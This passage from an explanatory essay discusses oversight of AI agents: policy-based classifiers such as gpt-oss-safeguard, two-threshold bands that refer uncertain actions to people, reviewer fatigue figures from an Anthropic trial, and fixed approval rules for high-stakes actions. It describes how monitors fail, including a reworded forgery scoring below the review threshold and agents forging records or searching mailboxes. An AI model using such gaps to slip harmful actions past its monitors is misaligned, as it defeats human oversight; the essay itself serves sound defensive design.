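The best evidence on accuracy comes from classifying online content. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) covers gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that label text under any policy a developer supplies. It reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still perform better. In one test, the larger of the two models gave the right label under every policy for only 46.3% of items, compared with 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5. This measure is harsh because one wrong label fails the whole item. If each item involved ten policies and errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 93% accuracy on each policy.

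OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that classifying content against a written policy works especially well when harms are new or changing, or when developers have too few examples to train a good classifier. Both conditions are likely in an office, where nobody has thousands of labelled scenes about matters such as expense reports. A company could add a written rule, such as one against revealing health information, in an afternoon.

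Such models still depend on labels. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, OpenAI trained the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard on policy-labelling tasks. It learned from the labels how to apply rules, but whoever writes the policy decides what the rules forbid. A written policy makes the designer's choices easier to debate than a majority vote hidden in a dataset, but they can still be wrong. If the policy doesn't cover discrimination, for example, the model has no instruction to stop a letting agent from turning away a Roma family.

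A policy suits limits that people can state in advance. A moral classifier can complement it because it may catch a wrong that the policy omits. When the two disagree, the agent has a good reason to ask a person.

### Sending uncertain actions to a person

An agent abstains when it leaves a decision to somebody else. The usual method uses two thresholds. The agent may take an action that scores at or below the lower threshold, must not take an action that scores above the upper threshold, and asks a person about anything in between.

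With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7, only the mailbox search in the expense example is treated differently. It scores 0.62, so it goes to a person, who can find out whether the department shares the mailbox. The forgery, at 0.94, is still forbidden, and the honest note, at 0.07, is still allowed. If the person takes an hour to answer, the agent misses its deadline, so it should file the note unless the search is worth the wait.

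The next example uses the earlier 10,000 actions, of which 100 are wrong, and the same overlapping bell curves. The first row uses a single threshold that catches 90% of the wrong actions. The narrow band runs from that threshold to the one that would catch only 50%. The wide band runs from the threshold that would catch 99% to the same upper end. Each referral takes two minutes, and reviewers approve every acceptable action. A careful reviewer stops 90% of the wrong actions they see, while a tired one stops 13.6%, the rate for the testers in Anthropic's trial.

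| | Acceptable actions blocked | Actions referred | Hours of review | Misses, careful reviewer | Misses, tired reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No band | 990 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Narrow band | 51 | 979 | 33 | 14 | 45 |
| Wide band | 51 | 4,020 | 134 | 6 | 43 |

The narrow band slightly increases the number of misses, because the classifier would have blocked all 40 wrong actions in it and a careful reviewer approves four of them. It takes 33 hours of review and lets the agent take 939 acceptable actions that the single threshold would have blocked. The wide band reduces misses if the reviewer is careful, but takes more than three working weeks of review. With a tired reviewer, both bands are much worse than having no reviewer.

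Neither band sends the classifier's confident errors to human review. The reworded forgery scored 0.2, below the lower threshold of 0.3, so the agent goes ahead, and a larger search can make such misses more likely. Middling scores also identified disputed scenes poorly in ETHICS, so some cases people would dispute will fall outside the band.

### How much a reviewer adds

Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers gives a rough idea of what human review adds to a classifier. The classifier stopped 937 of the dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. Blocking whatever either of them rejected would have stopped 943, raising the rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

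If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. These commands were apparently harder for people to recognise too. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, so these numbers probably underestimate what an expert could add.

Attention also fades during a session: the testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after fifty or more requests for approval. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of such requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests that they pay more attention to larger questions, although a plan also gives them more to object to.

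Frequent human review interrupts an agent's work a great deal, even when the review works badly. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as it did under the previous default. A designer who wants people to notice serious wrongs should therefore ask them to review actions only rarely.

A system can refer actions to a person based on their possible consequences instead of their classifier scores. For example, a fixed rule could require a person's approval before the office agent permanently deletes records or reveals health information. Anthropic similarly recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. If 20 of the 10,000 actions fall under the rule and each takes ten minutes to review, the total is a little over three hours. The rule would also catch confident errors, because it sends an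 action to the reviewer even if the classifier scores it at 0.02.

But the designer has to list the kinds of action in advance. The list probably wouldn't include leaving Marta off the project team, because choosing a team is a routine task.
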